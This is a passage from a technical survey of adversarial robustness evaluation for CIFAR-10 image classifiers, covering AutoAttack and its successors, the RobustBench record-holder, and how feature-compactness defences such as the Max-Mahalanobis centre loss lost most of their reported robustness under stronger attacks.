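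### Cheaper and stronger successors

AutoAttack runs 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries on a CIFAR-10 image before counting it as robust. Much of the later work has tried to get the same result with less computation.

*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that starts each new attempt in directions that have already worked on the same network, and gives up on the images that seem hardest to change. On each of 47 networks, it reduced accuracy further than AutoAttack did, by about 0.1 percentage points on average, with roughly a tenth of the forward passes. The attack is adaptive in the sense that it tunes itself to each network, but it is still general-purpose, and nobody has to study the defence beforehand.

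*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) presents AutoAE, which builds a suite by repeatedly adding the attack that gains the most successes per extra step. It chooses the attacks using one adversarially trained network, then applies them unchanged to others. Its suites did at least as well as existing ones on all but one of 45 leading RobustBench defences, and set a new lowest accuracy on 29. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reported that another attack, BETA, matched AutoAttack on the top RobustBench models.

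None of these has replaced AutoAttack. In June 2026, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* still described it as widely considered the most reliable benchmark of its kind. Researchers still use it partly because its results differ little from its successors' on adversarially trained networks, and partly because it lets them easily compare new results with six years of old ones.

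Many researchers run only part of the suite to save time, which makes their figures harder to compare. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ran Square Attack and both forms of APGD on a quarter of the test images and obtained accuracies about half a point higher than those on the leaderboard. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran AutoAttack on 1,024 images. Bui and colleagues used about as many for ADR, and this is too few to detect most of the gains that compactness methods report.

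Running all four attacks and reporting their results separately can also help detect gradient masking. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) found that FAB and Square Attack added nothing to the two APGD attacks on its networks, as expected if the gradients were reliable. Square Attack did better than APGD on the defence that it reduced to 20.4% and on some of Li and colleagues' TRADES networks, which suggests gradient masking. *Auto-ART* (2026) automates this kind of check and compares attacks with and without access to the network's internals before a full evaluation.

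### The highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack and restricts entries to keep out defences that only disable gradient-based attacks. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks when they give a lower accuracy. In July 2026, Bunzel counted 186 adversarially trained models there, of which 98 were for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Those 98 averaged 53.4% robust accuracy, and the newest dated from 2024. The highest, 75.28%, came from WideResNet-94-16, a very large network, with an addition called MeanSparse.

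Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, using TRADES with β = 5 and ten attack steps per image. Without MeanSparse, it has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. It must have more than 316 million weights, the count for a version with 12 fewer layers.

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so Bartoldson and colleagues used generative models to make 300 million more, and mixed in one real image for every seven synthetic ones. They drew 500 million samples in all, and training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

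They chose these sizes by fitting scaling laws, formulas that predict the loss from the size of the network and the amount and quality of the data. The formulas indicated that the previous record-holder, at 70.69%, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network with less than a third as many weights reached 71.59% with the same amount of computation.

The TRADES network in Croce and Hein's re-evaluation used essentially the same loss but scored 53.1%, more than 20 points lower. Data and size probably account for much of the difference, but there were other changes, such as averaging the weights over the course of training and using a smoother activation function (the non-linear step between layers).

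The same formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, however much computation goes into training. To find out why, Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members and GPT-4 try to label the altered versions of the 2,629 test images that the network got wrong. They judged 727 invalid because the attack had hidden the object or made it look like one from another class. Leaving these out raises the network's score to 79.49%. The revised score is somewhat generous, since nobody checked for invalid images among those the network classified correctly, but it suggests that 100% is the wrong target at this perturbation budget.

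### MeanSparse and the absence of compactness losses

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method, also called MeanSparse, that changes a network after training. It adds an operation before each activation function that works on each channel (one of the parallel sets of features in a layer). The operation replaces values close to the channel's average over the training set with that average and leaves other values unchanged. The idea is that small variations around the average carry little information about the label but are useful to an attacker. Adding MeanSparse to the network of Bartoldson and colleagues raised its robust accuracy by 1.57 points and lowered its clean accuracy by 0.05.

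Amini and colleagues acknowledge that this masks gradients, because a small change to a value has no effect while the value stays near the average. They therefore ran two more tests on a small ResNet-18. Under Square Attack, a moderate setting of MeanSparse raised accuracy from 57.4% to 60.3%. They also designed an adaptive attack that avoids using the perturbation on values that MeanSparse would erase. Accuracy was 53.6% under this attack, compared with 53.9% under ordinary PGD, and was still two points above the 51.6% of the same network without MeanSparse.

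Both tests suggest that some of the gain is real, but neither is conclusive for the record-holder. The adaptive attack still takes its gradients through the masking operation. Athalye and colleagues dealt with a similar obstacle by substituting a smooth approximation, but Amini and colleagues describe no such attack. The underlying network's 73.71% is therefore a safer reference point than 75.28%.

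MeanSparse also removes variation in the features, but it is not a compactness loss. It is not used in training, and it pulls values towards an average over all classes rather than specifically gathering each class or separating it from the others. TRADES acts only on the network's predictions. The two previous record-holders did not rely on compactness either. One combined the same TRADES recipe with synthetic images, and the other modified its architecture.

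The success of the leading networks leaves open whether a compactness loss would help. ADR's best published result under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 is about 41.5%, but it came from a far smaller network trained without hundreds of millions of extra images. A fair comparison would add the loss to one of the leading networks and retrain it with everything else unchanged, which few research groups could afford.

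## Class-centre losses whose reported robustness vanished

ADR compares images in pairs, but a compactness loss can instead pull each image's features towards a centre for its class. Two groups published defences of this kind in 2019 and reported that they gave CIFAR-10 networks substantial robustness even without adversarial training. When outside researchers attacked the groups' released networks, robust accuracy fell to 0.28% for one and 0.00% for the other. The attack's step size mattered most against the first network, while the usual attack loss gave almost no gradient to follow on the second.

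### The prototype conformity loss

Mustafa and colleagues gave each class a trainable centre, which they called a prototype. For images with features $f_i$ and labels $y_i$, and *k* classes with centres $w_1$ to $w_k$, their prototype conformity loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PC}} = \sum_i \Big\{ \|f_i - w_{y_i}\|_2 - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq y_i}\big(\|f_i - w_j\|_2 + \|w_{y_i} - w_j\|_2\big)\Big\}.$$

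The first distance pulls an image's features towards the correct centre. The other two push the features away from the wrong centres and push the centres apart.

If an image's features lie 2 units from the correct centre and 10 from every wrong one, and the centres are 10 units apart, the image contributes 2 − (10 + 10) = −18 to the loss. Multiplying all features and centres by ten would lower this to −180 without making any perturbation less effective. Such scaling lowers this loss almost from the start, whereas it lowers ADR's global loss only once the classes are well separated.

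Mustafa and colleagues applied the loss at several depths, so that classes would be far apart in the intermediate layers as well as at the output. The full training loss is the cross-entropy plus one conformity loss for each chosen layer *l*:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + \sum_l \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PC}}^{(l)}.$$

Under ten steps of PGD at a budget of 0.03, a CIFAR-10 network kept 27.2% accuracy without adversarial training and 46.7% with it. An adaptive attack, in which PGD maximised the joint training loss instead of the cross-entropy alone, lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy only to 44.75%.

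Maximising the joint loss is not a good way to change the label, although it is a natural choice for an adaptive attack. To fool a nearest-centre classifier, an attack has to move the features closer to one wrong centre than to the correct one. The conformity loss averages the distances to all nine wrong centres, so maximising it pulls the features towards all nine at once, and these pulls partly cancel.

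Mustafa and colleagues also looked for and found three signs that their defence did not rely on gradient masking. Attacks with many steps did more damage than one-step attacks, attacks with access to the network did more than attacks without it, and accuracy fell as the allowed perturbation grew.

### Larger steps against the released network

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on a ResNet-110 that Mustafa and colleagues had released. They list its clean accuracy as 89.16% and its reported robust accuracy as 32.32%. AutoAttack reduced the robust accuracy to 0.28%, or 28 of the 10,000 test images. The perturbation budget was 8/255 (about 0.0314), which is too close to the original 0.03 to explain the drop.

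It is unclear whether this network was adversarially trained. Croce and Hein do not say, and neither 89.16% nor 32.32% matches a result in the original paper's tables. The 32.32% lies between the 27.2% and 46.7% that Mustafa and colleagues reported for their two versions. A final accuracy near zero suggests a network without adversarial training, since the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 44.04% in the same tests. But adversarial training can also fail if the attack used in training is too weak. The 0.28% therefore shows that the released network was not robust, but it is not a direct test of the 46.7% claim.

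Croce and Hein's other experiments point to the cause. They attacked the same network with ordinary PGD, using 100 steps, five restarts and three step sizes. With cross-entropy as the attack's loss, accuracy was 17.04% when each step was a tenth of the budget, 13.79% when it was a quarter and 4.39% when it was twice the budget. The Carlini–Wagner loss gave similar accuracies of 18.27%, 14.75% and 4.42%.

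On most other networks, the attack was weakest with the largest steps. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network, for instance, was 44.83% with steps of a quarter of the budget and 46.46% with steps of twice the budget. With such large steps, PGD resembles a random search loosely guided by gradients. Croce and Hein suggest that when such large steps work best, the defence has probably made the loss surface unsuitable for ordinary gradient attacks, which would be a form of gradient masking.

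The three signs could not rule this out, because each compares an attack only with a weaker one. Even if the loss surface causes PGD to fail on some images, PGD may still do better than a single-step attack or an attack without access to the network. The AutoAttack results fit this pattern. The cross-entropy attack left 8.16% accuracy and the gradient-free Square Attack left 33.91%, so the gradients were sound by the second sign. But the DLR attack left only 1.13% and FAB only 0.71%.

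### The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, fixed the class centres before training. Earlier work had found that learning to resist attacks can require far more data than ordinary learning. They hoped to make better use of CIFAR-10 without adding images, by packing the features more densely so that every image would have many neighbours of its own class.

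They argued that cross-entropy works against this. It depends only on differences between logits, so training can keep lowering it by moving features farther out, which spreads them thinly. Their replacement, the Max-Mahalanobis centre (MMC) loss, is half the squared distance from an image's features *z* to the centre of its class. At test time the network chooses the nearest centre:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MMC}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|z - \mu_y\|_2^2, \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\min_i \|z - \mu_i\|_2.$$

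All the centres $\mu_i$ lie at the same distance from the origin, 10 in the main experiments, and the smallest angle between any two is as large as possible. Two centres form the ends of a line segment, three form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. With ten classes, every pair is 14.9 units apart. The class means approach this same arrangement under neural collapse, so the MMC loss imposes from the start what long training with cross-entropy tends to produce.

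Fixing the centres avoids two problems of other compactness losses. The network cannot lower the loss by rescaling its features, because the centres do not move with them. The features also cannot all shrink to a single point, which can happen when the older centre loss learns its centres without a cross-entropy term. Unlike the distances in ADR, the squared distance in the MMC loss also pulls outliers harder than typical images.

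Pang and colleagues derived this formula for the density of the features around a point with loss *C*:

$$\text{density} \;\propto\; \frac{N_k\, p_k(C)}{C^{(d-1)/2}}.$$

Here $N_k$ is the number of training images in class *k*, $p_k(C)$ is the relative frequency of the loss value *C* among them, and *d* is the number of features. The exponent should be (*d* − 2)/2. The error arises because the proof uses the change in loss as the thickness of a thin shell of features, when it should use the change in distance. With either exponent, the density rises very steeply as the loss falls. With 64 features and the corrected exponent, halving *C* multiplies the density by about two billion if $p_k(C)$ stays the same.

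But high density does not imply robustness. Moving the features of the same 50,000 images closer together provides no new information about altered images. In Su and colleagues' experiments with standard networks, PGD moved images' features into another class's cluster. If the same happens here, an altered image's many close neighbours will belong to the wrong class.

### The original tests of the MMC loss

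Pang and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 with each of several losses. The table gives accuracy under 50 steps of untargeted PGD at two perturbation budgets. The last column gives the average length of the smallest perturbation that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed to change the predicted label. In both adversarially trained networks, the training attack was also untargeted.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | Smallest perturbation |
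|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.9% | 3.6% | 2.6% | 0.07 |
| Centre loss with cross-entropy | 92.8% | 4.3% | 2.9% | 0.07 |
| MMC with random centres | 92.3% | 18.4% | 11.6% | not given |
| MMC | 92.7% | 24.8% | 17.5% | 0.17 |
| Adversarial training, cross-entropy | 80.9% | 53.9% | 21.5% | 0.68 |
| Adversarial training, MMC | 81.8% | 55.0% | 27.7% | 0.73 |

Without adversarial training, the MMC loss appeared to raise robust accuracy from 3.6% to 24.8% with almost no drop in clean accuracy or increase in computing time. Random centres, which are less evenly spread, gave most of this gain, and Pang and colleagues concluded that dense features caused much of it.

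The perturbation lengths in the last column should have raised doubts about the MMC network's reported robustness. A perturbation of length 0.17, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 pixel values, changes each by 0.003, a tenth of the budget of 8/255. Carlini and Wagner's attack can spread its changes unevenly, so this doesn't prove that the perturbations fit within the budget. But the perturbations that fooled the MMC network were only a quarter as long as those that fooled the adversarially trained networks, which is hard to reconcile with its accuracy under PGD being nearly half theirs.

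Pang and colleagues designed attacks on the MMC loss itself, because an attack on cross-entropy might not suit their network. The untargeted attack used PGD to maximise the distance between the features and the correct centre, while the targeted attack used it to minimise the distance to a wrong centre.

The untargeted version is flawed because the features can move away from the correct centre without approaching any other. Moving them 10 units straight outwards from the correct centre raises the MMC loss from 0 to 50 without changing the label. Moving them 7.5 units towards a wrong centre changes the label but raises the loss only to about 28. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent, meaning that a higher value does not imply a more successful attack. Even a perfect optimiser could then miss adversarial examples that exist.

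As a further check, Pang and colleagues used SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients by querying the network at randomly chosen nearby images. Accuracy under the untargeted attack was 57.0% with 128 queries per estimate, 41.0% with 4,096 and 37.0% with 8,192. They noted that these figures were approaching the 36.0% left by ten steps of white-box PGD, and took this as evidence against gradient masking. But SPSA still follows a loss, and a more accurate estimate of its gradient doesn't help if following that loss is a poor way to find adversarial images. Accuracy was also still falling when they stopped adding queries, and 50 steps of PGD had already reduced it to 24.8%.

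### How the accuracy fell to zero

Croce and Hein tested two of Pang and colleagues' networks, a ResNet-110 without adversarial training and a ResNet-32 with it. For comparison, the table includes Mustafa and colleagues' released network and Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, a much larger WideResNet-34-10. All attacks had a budget of 8/255.

| Accuracy | Prototype conformity | MMC | MMC with adversarial training | Mądry and colleagues |
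|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 89.16% | 93.52% | 80.89% | 87.14% |
| Originally reported, under attack | 32.32% | 31.4% | 55.0% | 47.04% |
| APGD with cross-entropy | 8.16% | 89.48% | 57.07% | 44.75% |
| APGD with targeted DLR | 1.13% | 0.00% | 43.50% | 44.28% |
| FAB | 0.71% | 0.00% | 44.06% | 44.75% |
| Square Attack | 33.91% | 35.82% | 49.73% | 53.10% |
| AutoAttack (all four) | 0.28% | 0.00% | 43.48% | 44.04% |

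Attacking with cross-entropy lowered the accuracy of the MMC network that had not been adversarially trained by only four points, while the DLR attack and FAB each found an adversarial example for every image the network had classified correctly. Ordinary PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at about 86% at all three step sizes, with or without momentum. When Croce and Hein changed only the loss, to Carlini–Wagner, accuracy fell to between 0.47% and 1.88%.

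Robust accuracy was 35.82% under Square Attack, far below the 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack. An evaluator who ran only these two attacks would have seen a clear sign of gradient masking. But the Square Attack result was close to the 37.0% that Pang and colleagues obtained on their smaller network with SPSA, which is also gradient-free, and both figures greatly overstated the robustness.

Tramèr and colleagues broke the MMC loss independently. They first looked at the logits, which for this network are the negative squared distances to the centres. The largest logit was usually near 0 and the others around −200, as expected from the spacing of the centres. Features exactly on the correct centre would have a logit of 0 for that class and about −222 for each of the others, whose centres are 14.9 units away.

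Dividing the logits by a constant is enough to defeat defensive distillation, but when Tramèr and colleagues tried it on the MMC network, accuracy fell only from 24% to 18%. They then dropped cross-entropy and minimised the squared distance from the features to a wrong centre,

$$\|z - \mu_t\|_2^2,$$

repeating the attack for each wrong class *t* and counting an image as robust only if every attempt failed. At a budget of 0.031, this left less than 0.5% accuracy.

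### Why the objective had to match the decision rule

The network changes its answer as soon as the features are closer to some wrong centre than to the correct one, so an attack needs a loss that measures progress towards that point. The gradients with respect to the features show which losses do. If $p_i$ is the probability that the softmax function assigns to class *i*, the gradient of the cross-entropy is

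$$\nabla_z \mathrm{CE} = 2\sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,(\mu_i - \mu_y).$$

Each wrong centre attracts the features in proportion to its probability. With a gap of 222 between the logits, all these probabilities round to zero, and so does the gradient. As the features move a distance *s* towards one wrong centre, the gap shrinks to 222 − 29.8*s*. That centre's probability is too small to store until *s* reaches about 4, which is more than halfway to the boundary at 7.45, so a cross-entropy attack would have no gradient to follow before then.

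The attack by Tramèr and colleagues moves the features along the vector 2($\mu_t$ − *z*), which points straight at the target centre and is longest when the features are far from it. Its length is 29.8 at the start. The Carlini–Wagner loss gives the vector 2($\mu_t$ − $\mu_y$), where *t* is the closest wrong class, and its length is 29.8 everywhere. In Croce and Hein's tests, a standard loss worked nearly as well as one designed for the defence because both depend directly on the distances that decide the label.

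The same formula may explain why dividing the logits was not enough. After division by a very large constant, all ten classes have a probability near 0.1, and the attractions towards the nine wrong centres add up to one towards the origin, which is equally far from every centre. The features must move 10 units in that direction before the label can change, compared with 7.45 units if they move directly towards one wrong centre. Attacking the wrong classes one at a time makes the features take the shorter path.

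The successful attacks also show how far perturbations can move the features. By the margin condition, if clean features lie within *r* of the correct centre, an attack must move them by at least 7.45 − *r* to succeed. Attacks succeeded on almost every image, so they must have moved the features at least that far in almost every case. The MMC loss had given the clean features wide, regular spacing, but without adversarial training it was never computed on the features of altered images.

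The original paper by Pang and colleagues has a section on adaptive attacks, so Tramèr and colleagues' statement that it had no analysis of them is inaccurate. The targeted version of Pang and colleagues' attack minimises essentially the same distance, but it still left 26.6% accuracy after 50 steps. One likely reason is that it tried only one target per image. At a budget of 8/255, targeted attacks on their adversarially trained networks left about 14 to 22 points more accuracy than untargeted ones with the same number of steps, which would be surprising if the targeted attacks had tried all nine wrong classes.

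The released code may have contributed to the disagreement. According to *Max Mahalanobis Training*, the code page of Pang and colleagues, users who want an adaptive attack must edit a function in CleverHans, an external attack library. Without this change, the scripts attack the cross-entropy loss instead.

### Replies from the designers

Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen defences before publishing their attacks. The designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the designers of the other, which Tramèr and colleagues don't identify, did not respond. The exception is unlikely to be the MMC loss, because Pang was the first author of three of the thirteen papers, and if he had not responded, there would probably have been three exceptions.

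*Max Mahalanobis Training* offers trained networks for download and does not mention either re-evaluation. Mustafa and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly to the AutoAttack result.

### What remained after adversarial training

The MMC network with adversarial training lost 11.5 points under AutoAttack but kept 43.48%. Adversarial training changes what the loss does, because it now pulls the features of altered images towards the correct centre. Pang and colleagues point out that training on both the clean image *x* and its altered copy *x′* would also limit the distance between their features, since

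$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|z(x) - z(x')\|_2^2 \;\le\; \|z(x) - \mu_y\|_2^2 + \|z(x') - \mu_y\|_2^2.$$

The MMC loss would then enforce local and global compactness together. However, *Max Mahalanobis Training* reports that the models in the MMC experiments were trained only on the altered images, so the first term on the right was absent.

Comparing the 43.48% with the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' network reveals little about the MMC loss, because that network is much larger and its clean accuracy is six points higher. Cross-entropy with adversarial training on the same ResNet-32 is a fairer baseline. In Pang and colleagues' own tests at 8/255, the MMC loss scored 55.0%, only 1.1 points above cross-entropy's 53.9%.

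The gains looked much larger at 16/255, especially when the training attack was targeted. In that setting, the MMC network's accuracy under 50-step PGD was 45.1%, compared with 16.0% for the cross-entropy network. But doubling the budget had lowered the MMC network's accuracy by only 8.4 points, from 53.5%, while the cross-entropy network's accuracy fell by 31.8 points. Such a small drop suggests that the attack was failing. AutoAttack results support this suspicion for the MMC network that Croce and Hein tested, whose accuracy was 13.6 points lower under the DLR attack than under the cross-entropy attack. For Mądry and colleagues' network, the difference was 0.5 points.

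The MMC loss may have made adversarial training less effective. Several networks with ordinary adversarial training lost about 3 to 5 points when Croce and Hein re-evaluated them. If the ResNet-32 with cross-entropy had lost as much from its 53.9%, it would have kept about 49% to 51%, well above the MMC network's 43.48%. This is an extrapolation, because no one appears to have run AutoAttack on the cross-entropy network.

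## Metric, contrastive and angular losses combined with adversarial training

Networks trained with the class-centre losses were robust only when they were also trained on adversarial examples. Many other compactness losses are designed for adversarial training. Unlike ADR, most of them depend on angles or relative distances, so a network can't lower them just by shrinking its features. Several have been tested with AutoAttack, and they usually beat a sound adversarially trained baseline by a few points at most.

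### Triplets with an adversarial anchor

A triplet loss compares three images at a time: an anchor, a positive from the same class and a negative from another class. It falls to zero once the anchor is closer to the positive than to the negative by a chosen margin. Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, made the anchor an adversarial example. Writing *a′* for its features, and *p* and *n* for the features of the clean positive and negative, the loss is

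$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{trip}} = \max\{0,\; D(a',p) - D(a',n) + \alpha\}, \qquad D(u,v) = 1 - \frac{|u\cdot v|}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

The distance *D* depends only on the angle between two feature vectors, so the features need no separate normalisation. It is 0 when the vectors lie along the same line and 1 when they are at right angles. The positive is a random image of the anchor's class, and the negative is whichever image from another class in the minibatch has features closest to the anchor's. Mao and colleagues added this loss to the cross-entropy on the altered image, along with a small penalty on the length of the feature vectors.

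Suppose the features of an altered cat image lie at 40° on a plane, those of a clean cat at 0° and those of the nearest dog at 60°, and α is 0.1. The altered cat's distance is 0.234 to the clean cat and 0.060 to the dog, which gives a loss of 0.274. If training moves the altered cat to 20°, the two distances swap and the loss drops to zero. If the dog were instead picked at random, it might lie at 90°, a distance of 0.357 from the altered cat at 40°. The loss would then already be zero, and the network would learn nothing from this example even though the altered cat is only 20° from the nearest dog.

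On CIFAR-10, the choice of negative made a large difference to robustness, but this was clear only under a stronger attack. Under 20 steps of PGD, a network trained with random negatives had 49.94% accuracy, close to the 51.59% of the network trained with the nearest negatives. With 20 restarts, their accuracies were 45.55% and 50.03%, compared with 45.21% for plain adversarial training. Searching for the nearest negative among 250 images raised the time per training step from 1.8 to 2.3 seconds. Searching among 2,000 raised it to 6.0 seconds without making the network more robust.

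The triplet network's lead over plain adversarial training shrank as the attacks grew stronger, from 5.9 points under PGD with one start to 4.8 points with 20 restarts. In the 2020 re-evaluation with AutoAttack, the lead was 3.4 points. The triplet network had 47.41% accuracy, compared with a reported 50.03%, and the network of Mądry and colleagues, which has the same architecture, had 44.04%. The Mądry network is probably the baseline that Mao and colleagues used, since both have a clean accuracy of 87.14%.

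Even so, the comparison uses only one training run per method. A ResNet-50 that another group trained with plain adversarial training kept 49.25% accuracy in the same re-evaluation, so other details of training can matter more than the triplet loss. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, accuracy under PGD with 20 restarts rose by only 1.2 points, while clean accuracy fell by 3.9. Mao and colleagues ran eight l-infinity attacks, including one that transfers adversarial examples from another model, but none targeted the features that their loss acts on.

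A second triplet defence from the same year is closer to ADR's local loss. In *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Training*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2019) also used an altered image as the anchor, but took its clean original as the positive. The negative came from the class the network mistook the altered image for. They measured distance as the largest difference in any single output of the last layer, without normalising. They tested mainly with FGSM and Carlini and Wagner's attack, and the networks they trained against gradient attacks had almost no robustness to Carlini and Wagner's.

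They also added the triplet loss to defences that had already been broken. With the pixel recoding that Athalye and colleagues defeated, for example, the error rate under a gradient attack fell from 20.9% to 13.4%. That is more than ten points lower than the best networks on RobustBench achieve on CIFAR-10, so the attack was almost certainly failing.

### Hypersphere embedding

Instead of adding a loss on the features, a designer can change how the classifier uses them. In 2020, Pang, Yang and colleagues, in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, divided each image's features and each class's weight vector by their lengths. (Pang had also led the work on the Max-Mahalanobis loss.) Each class score is then the cosine of the angle θ between the features and that class's weights, and the training loss is

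$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{HE}} = -\log \frac{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)}}{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)} + \sum_{j\neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}.$$

The loss pulls the features towards the direction of the correct class and pushes them away from those of the other classes. The margin *m*, set to 0.2, lowers the correct class's score during training, so the network has to separate the classes by a wider angle to reach the same loss. The scale *s*, set to 15, lets the probabilities come close to 0 and 1. The method needs no pairs or triplets and hardly slows training. One fast form of adversarial training took 11.5 minutes with it and 11.4 without.

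On CIFAR-10, with a WideResNet-34-10, hypersphere embedding appeared to raise accuracy under 20 steps of PGD from 53.97% to 59.36%. Pang and colleagues then ran an adaptive version of PGD that maximised the training loss, including its scale and margin. Accuracy fell to 55.25%, which cut the gain from 5.4 points to 1.3. With 500 steps, the adaptive attack cut the gain from 6.0 points to 0.9.

The scale probably explains most of the difference. If the cosine is 0.8 for the correct class, 0.5 for its closest rival and −0.1 for each of the other eight classes, then without the factor of 15 the softmax probabilities are so even that the rival receives only 19% of the weight that the cross-entropy gradient places on the wrong classes. The rest goes to eight classes that the attack has little chance of reaching. With the factor, the rival receives 99.9%.

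The ablation fits this explanation. Under ordinary PGD, normalising only the features gave 54.46% accuracy and normalising only the weights gave 53.93%, both close to the baseline. Normalising both gave 58.95%. All the scores lie between −1 and 1 only when both have length 1, and this is when ordinary PGD should work worst. Pang and colleagues did not repeat the ablation with the adaptive attack.

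Their AutoAttack figure, 53.16%, has no matching baseline. In *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*, Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025) later trained a ResNet-18 with and without hypersphere embedding under the same settings. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.29% with the embedding and 48.20% without it on CIFAR-10, and 25.73% with it and 24.98% without it on CIFAR-100. The two differences are in opposite directions, and each is a little over one standard error. At present there is no good evidence that hypersphere embedding makes an adversarially trained network more robust.

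### Supervised contrastive losses

A contrastive loss compares an anchor with many images at once. Let $z_i$ be the anchor's features scaled to length 1, $P(i)$ the other images of its class in the batch, and $A(i)$ all the other images. The supervised version is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sup}} = -\sum_i \frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p\in P(i)} \log \frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a\in A(i)} e^{z_i\cdot z_a/\tau}}.$$

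The loss falls when the anchor becomes more similar to images of its own class than to the rest of the batch. If every similarity rises by the same amount, the numerator and denominator grow by the same factor, so the loss doesn't change. The temperature τ sets how much the closest images dominate the loss. At a low temperature, nearly all the repulsion comes from the few negatives most similar to the anchor.

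In 2021, Bui and colleagues moved from ADR's pair distances to a contrastive loss because of this relative comparison. ADR had hardly changed the relative geometry of the classes, but the contrastive loss did. They included the altered copies among the images to compare and used the network's current predictions to select the most relevant pairs. One such rule kept only 42.8% of the positives and 6.3% of the negatives.

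The effect on robustness is less clear than that on geometry. In their own AutoAttack tests, the contrastive loss slightly lowered accuracy on one network and slightly raised it on another. In *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested a simplified version on a ResNet-18, with the contrastive loss and adversarial cross-entropy but no selection of pairs. Its accuracy under PGD was 41.42% on CIFAR-10, nearly eight points lower than with their plain adversarial training, and about three points lower on CIFAR-100.

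### Feature scattering and the choice of training attack

In all the methods so far, the training attack perturbs images to make the classifier err, and the feature loss acts on the resulting images. The attack could instead maximise a distance between features, which is what local compactness is meant to limit. Haichao Zhang and Jianyu Wang did this in 2019 with feature scattering. Their attack does not use the labels, and it perturbs a whole batch so that the set of altered features lies as far as possible from the set of clean ones. The network then learns to classify the altered images.

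Feature scattering had a reported robust accuracy of 60.6% on CIFAR-10, but AutoAttack reduced this to 36.64%. That is 7.4 points below the network of Mądry and colleagues, which was trained with the ordinary method that feature scattering was supposed to improve. Feature scattering did have higher clean accuracy, at 89.98%. AutoAttack also reduced the robust accuracy of a related method by Zhang and Wei Xu from 68.7% to 36.45%.

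The results of the individual attacks in the suite suggest gradient masking. Feature scattering kept 64.42% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack but only 59.12% under the gradient-free Square Attack. Its accuracy was 37.29% under the attack that targets each wrong class in turn, almost 12 points lower than the 48.96% under an untargeted attack with the same kind of loss. On the network of Mądry and colleagues, targeting made a difference of less than two points.

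The training attack is one likely cause. As with the untargeted attack on the Max-Mahalanobis loss, the perturbations that move the features most may not be the ones most likely to fool the classifier. The network would then train on few perturbations that move features a shorter distance but straight towards a wrong class.

### Adversarial Feature Alignment

Park and colleagues also let the training attack act on the features, but they gave it the labels. In Adversarial Feature Alignment (AFA), the anchor is an altered image, and the loss compares it only with clean images:

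$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AFA}} = -\sum_i \frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p\in P(i)} \log \frac{e^{z'_i\cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a\in A(i)} e^{z'_i\cdot z_a/\tau}}.$$

PGD perturbs each image to maximise the AFA loss, which moves the image's features away from its own class and towards the others. Training then minimises the ordinary contrastive loss on clean images plus twice the AFA loss, which draws the features of each class together and pulls those of the perturbed images back to their own class. Both losses use the normalised outputs of a small projection head. Park and colleagues then discard the head, freeze the feature extractor and train a linear classifier on adversarial examples.

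They motivate AFA with a condition much like the margin condition. If the two closest images from different classes are farther apart than the two most distant images of the same class, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image makes no mistakes. AFA moved a ResNet-18 towards this condition. Between training images and clean test images, the smallest distance between classes rose from 0.97 under plain adversarial training to 3.67 under AFA, and the largest distance within a class fell from 22.7 to 18.1. But the largest within-class distance was still about five times the smallest between-class distance, so the guarantee does not apply.

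On CIFAR-10, AFA reaches 91.01% clean accuracy and 52.05% under AutoAttack, compared with 83.77% and 38.15% for plain adversarial training. The 38.15% baseline is suspiciously low. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues trained the same architecture to almost the same clean accuracy, 83.78%, and measured 48.20% under AutoAttack, which would cut AFA's lead from 13.9 points to 3.9. The strongest baseline in Park and colleagues' own comparison, which perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training, reached 49.57% under AutoAttack, 2.5 points less than AFA.

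On CIFAR-100, AFA reached 19.02% robust accuracy, compared with 14.57% for Park and colleagues' baseline. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues measured 24.98% for plain adversarial training, six points higher than AFA, but with clean accuracy eight points lower. AFA may therefore have gained clean accuracy by losing some robustness.

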